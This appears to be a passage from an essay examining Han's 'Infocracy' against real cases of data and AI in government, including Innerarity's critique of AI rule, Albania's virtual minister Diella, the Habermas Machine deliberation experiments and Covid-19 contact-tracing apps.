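The machine could collect citizens' views on such trade-offs as they arise. Sætra points to WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design an algorithm for transporting donated food. The project made the service more efficient, and people judged the results fairer. But the more often a machine has to consult citizens, the more its government resembles the politics it was supposed to replace. Sætra now sounds more protective of that politics. A University of Oslo page on his work reports his view that democracy may need new and stronger defences if human involvement in politics matters to us, and that we should resist careless talk of "democratic" AI.

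### Innerarity on problems that nobody has defined

Innerarity (2023) argues in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* that machines would govern badly, an objection that does not rely on a moral prohibition. Computing a solution requires a defined problem, and in politics people often disagree about what the problem is. Members of a council might see the same situation as falling enrolment, as rents that drive young families out, or as a neighbourhood about to lose its last meeting place. Each description calls for different data and a different remedy.

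Innerarity grants that algorithms are excellent where a question needs a lot of data or precise measurement. He thinks politics proper begins when people have learned everything they can, heard the experts, used every available technique, and still do not know what to do. Somebody then has to decide, and because the evidence did not settle the question, others may dispute the decision and later reverse it. This is why he thinks laypeople should have the last word over experts. He allows that AI could take over anyway, but says it would make a series of bad decisions on the central questions of politics.

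Part of his case is dated. In 2023 he wrote that algorithms work with binary categories, struggle with context and need an enormous number of pictures to recognise a cat, which a child can do after seeing two. That describes older programs better than systems that write research mathematics. A current model could describe the school question in all three ways and add a fourth. So "impossibility" is too strong if it means that no machine can handle an ill-defined problem. But no machine can discover which description the town has settled on while the town is still divided, because it hasn't settled on one.

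Innerarity also holds that democracy usually produces better decisions than its rivals but owes its legitimacy to popular authorisation. If he is right, even a perfect record would not entitle Sætra's box to govern. A town might vote to authorise it, but that vote would have to remain open to challenge like any other political decision. The townspeople would therefore need to keep the power to switch the box off, and enough practice in arguing with one another to decide when they should.

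## Does the argument fit what governments do with data and AI?

The town that hands its school to a machine is a thought experiment, and Han does little to connect it with any real government. Sánchez Lorda complains that *Infocracy* lacks data, names no model of democracy, treats internet users as passive victims and proposes no alternative.

Han's argument depends on a model of democracy that he does not specify. Sánchez Lorda points out that filter bubbles do different harm under liberal, deliberative and republican models. Han's reliance on Habermas commits him to the deliberative one, in which citizens must be able to contest the reasons for a decision. Someone who thinks democracy mainly lets voters dismiss bad governments could accept a great deal of automation, as long as elections continue. So when Han writes that rule by data would end democracy, he means democracy as Habermas understands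 it.

Han has a partial answer to the criticism that his users are passive, since they indoctrinate themselves without much outside help. But Sánchez Lorda is right that the users in his book never notice what is happening and object. She is also right that the book offers no alternative. Han later called in Oviedo for politicians to regulate technology, but this fell well short of a plan.

### Albania's virtual minister

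The case closest to Han's forecast is in Albania. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet whose minister for artificial intelligence was a program called Diella, which had started as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. Rama promised that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Public procurement is a tempting place to try this because bids come with prices and specifications, Albania has long struggled with corruption, and a program has no relatives to favour.

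Diella has no legal powers. A presidential decree of 12 September made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and the list of ministers the president approved three days later did not include it. According to DW, the constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person because a minister has to deliberate, vote and bear responsibility.

Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry with no basis in law. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. In its announcement, printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court said that the use of AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers.

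The full reasons followed on 9 November. In the extracts in Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the majority describes Diella as an instrument for processing procurement data. The court held that it had no appointment to review, because Diella is neither a person nor an office-holder, and that the passages affected only the prime minister and laid down no general rule it could test. Two dissenting judges would have struck the passages down.

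The ruling makes it fairly clear that the officials who hold powers by law answer for Diella, and that Rama answers for the system as a whole. But it leaves critics little to contest until an official relies on what the program produces.

In February 2026 the IT expert Besmir Semanaj saw no public evidence that Diella, Albania's virtual minister, had begun making decisions on its own, as Shehu reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026). The actor Anila Bisha was suing the government for €1 million because Diella has her face and voice. She says she agreed to lend them to a chatbot for one year and nobody told her about the ministry. Anti-corruption prosecutors were also investigating the state agency that runs Diella. In December 2025 a court had ordered measures including house arrest against senior officials there over suspected irregularities in public tenders.

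On 17 November 2026, eight days after the court published its reasons, the public broadcaster still referred to "Minister Diella" in Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026), a report on a new model of centralised procurement. In his speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that work on the new electronic system was ready to begin. Diella is to collect each company's documents from more than forty public registers and supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. The agency's summary adds that humans will still make the decisions.

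Rama also said that officials negotiated 31 per cent of procurement procedures directly, without competition, in 2012, but only 2.4 per cent in the past year. If he is right, Albania made this progress through ordinary laws and administration, before the new system existed.

So Diella has not replaced discussion in Albania, though it did narrow it for a while. BiEPAG (2025), a group of policy researchers on the Balkans, objected that Rama had made the appointment without public debate. When parliament met on 18 September to discuss the government's programme, Rama gave the floor to a video of the avatar, whose script included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition deputies walked out and the session ended within minutes. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the opposition had debated an avatar instead of the government's programme or legitimacy.

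The Albanian case looks much more like infocracy in Han's first sense, democracy degraded into spectacle, than like the future rule by data he describes. His dataists expect computer scientists to replace politicians, whereas in Albania a politician used a computer program to hold the public's attention.

Han could reply that an official can "supervise" a system without being able to explain its results. Suppose a builder loses the contract for a school roof by two points. If the official can explain the two points and the builder can dispute them, the official is still making a validity claim and the builder can test it, even if Diella calculated the scores. If the official can only say that the system produced the score, the decision still follows digital rationality, although a person signed it. The Constitutional Court's ruling forbids any transfer of powers, but it cannot by itself stop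 an official from approving the system's results without examining them.

### AI inside the discussion

Other projects use AI to help people discuss things. In October 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, described a system called the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in Science. People in small groups each wrote down an opinion on a question of British policy. A language model drafted many group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings, much as an election combines ballots, and showed the group the top-ranked statements. The members rated these and criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to write a new set.

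The experiments involved 5,734 people in total. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. The mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to write well, so the result does not show that the machine writes better than a professional mediator. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position, and the findings were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population. The language model used is now several generations old, and a current one would presumably write better drafts.

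Better drafts would not settle whether the design supports communicative rationality. At the council meeting, the mother could write that the forecast leaves out ninety houses, and the machine might draft a proposal to keep the school open until the council has revised its figures. The education officer might well accept it. Her objection would then have changed the outcome, which Pentland's badges and Azuma's database could not guarantee. But she and the officer would never have answered each other. The machine also selects statements by their predicted approval and does not check facts, so it could choose a vague, inoffensive statement over a true one. Habermas distinguishes agreement, where the same reasons convince everyone, from a compromise everyone can live with, and a high rating does not show which of the two a group has reached.

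Han could say that the machine has replaced the listening he thinks people have lost. He would be partly right. Participants changed their minds after reading statements that contained other people's views, so they were not deaf to the Other, but a program had rewritten those views to be acceptable to them.

AI can also help people discuss politics without mediating between them. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues published an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans argued in pairs about gun regulation. A language model suggested more polite or attentive ways to phrase a message, and the writer could ignore the suggestions. People whose partners had this help reported better conversations, but opinions on guns did not shift. Because each person still had to answer the other, this is a clearer case of AI supporting communicative rationality than the Habermas Machine, even though it produced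 no agreement.

Local government has tried something closer to Rousseau's silent assembly. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on one another's suggestions. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used AI to sort and summarise the results. Polis, the platform they used, has no reply button because its designers wanted to prevent the quarrels that replies produce, so residents also cannot ask what an idea would cost. The exercise helped to find out what to discuss, and the residents, unlike people who merely leave traces, knew what they were voting on. It would have had the fault Han describes if it had replaced the discussion itself.

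People also have to be willing to use such tools. In a 2025 survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be worse. This reluctance varied with their attitudes to AI. A government that relied on AI mediators might bring in some people who stay away from council meetings but lose others who distrust AI.

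Pentland himself has moved in this direction. *Generative AI for Pro-Democracy Platforms*, which he published in 2024 with the political scientist Lily Tsai and others, gives a framework for judging when AI helps or harms online deliberation. He has also worked on Deliberation.io, a platform for public discussion, and his 2025 book *Shared Wisdom* is about how to fit technology to the ways people learn from one another. None of this was available to Han in 2021. Pentland is now a poor example of someone who thinks communication has become obsolete, though the designers of a discussion platform have the same power over its users as his team had over eToro's.

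### Tracing contacts during Covid-19

Pentland's most concrete promise was that a government able to see an epidemic spread could stop it. England and Wales tested a modest version of this idea from 24 September 2020 with the NHS COVID-19 app. The app had phones exchange random codes over Bluetooth and did not map anyone's behaviour. When a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, it alerted people whose phones had recently been close to the user's for long enough.

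Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in Nature in 2021 how many infections the NHS COVID-19 app had prevented. About 16.5 million people, or 28 per cent of the population, used the app regularly, and it sent roughly 1.7 million alerts by the end of 2020. About 6 per cent of the people alerted went on to test positive, a similar share to contacts traced by hand. A model of how alerts break chains of transmission gave an estimate of 284,000 cases prevented, while a comparison of similar neighbouring areas with different levels of use gave 594,000. The estimates are far apart, and people in areas with high use may also be more careful in other ways, but even the lower figure is substantial.

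It is also far from stopping an epidemic, and England went into another national lockdown in January 2021. One reason is that the app only registers an encounter if both people use it. If users were spread evenly, 28 per cent uptake would cover about 8 per cent of encounters (0.28 × 0.28). Even if only a third of the population refused, the app would miss more than half of encounters. Pentland expected people to be willing to share their data if they controlled it, but in this case most did not take part.

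Governments also had to make political decisions that the data did not settle. In July 2021 the app sent more than 600,000 alerts in a single week, and employers complained that they had no staff left. The government then changed the app to look back two days instead of five for contacts of people who tested positive without symptoms. Deciding how many infections to accept for fewer missed shifts is like setting the price of a child's hour, and ministers had to do it in public. In Singapore, the government had assured people that it would use data from its TraceTogether system only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could have the data too. After an outcry, parliament passed a law that limited police use to investigations of serious crimes.

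South Korea came closer to the view from above that Pentland wanted. Its tracers could combine phone locations, card payments and camera footage, and local authorities published where infected people had been. When an outbreak in May 2020 involved gay clubs in Seoul, many men feared that a test would expose them to their families and employers. The city responded by offering anonymous tests. An official who understood the men's objection could get them to come forward, which more surveillance would not have done.

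In these countries, data helped control the disease while people continued to challenge its use, sometimes successfully. Han was more pessimistic. In an essay for El País in March 2020, he credited digital surveillance with much of Asia's success against the virus and warned that China would be able to sell its police state as a model.

Events in China later provided better evidence for his fears than anything in *Infocracy*. The country's health-code apps showed a green, yellow or red code that determined who could board a train or enter a building. In June 2022, people who could not withdraw their savings from several rural banks in Henan province planned to protest in the provincial capital, but found that their codes had turned red even though they had no link to any infection. The authorities later admitted that officials had assigned red codes to 1,317 depositors, and punished five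 of the officials. The system served to keep depositors away from the protest, but officials, not an algorithm, decided to use it that way.
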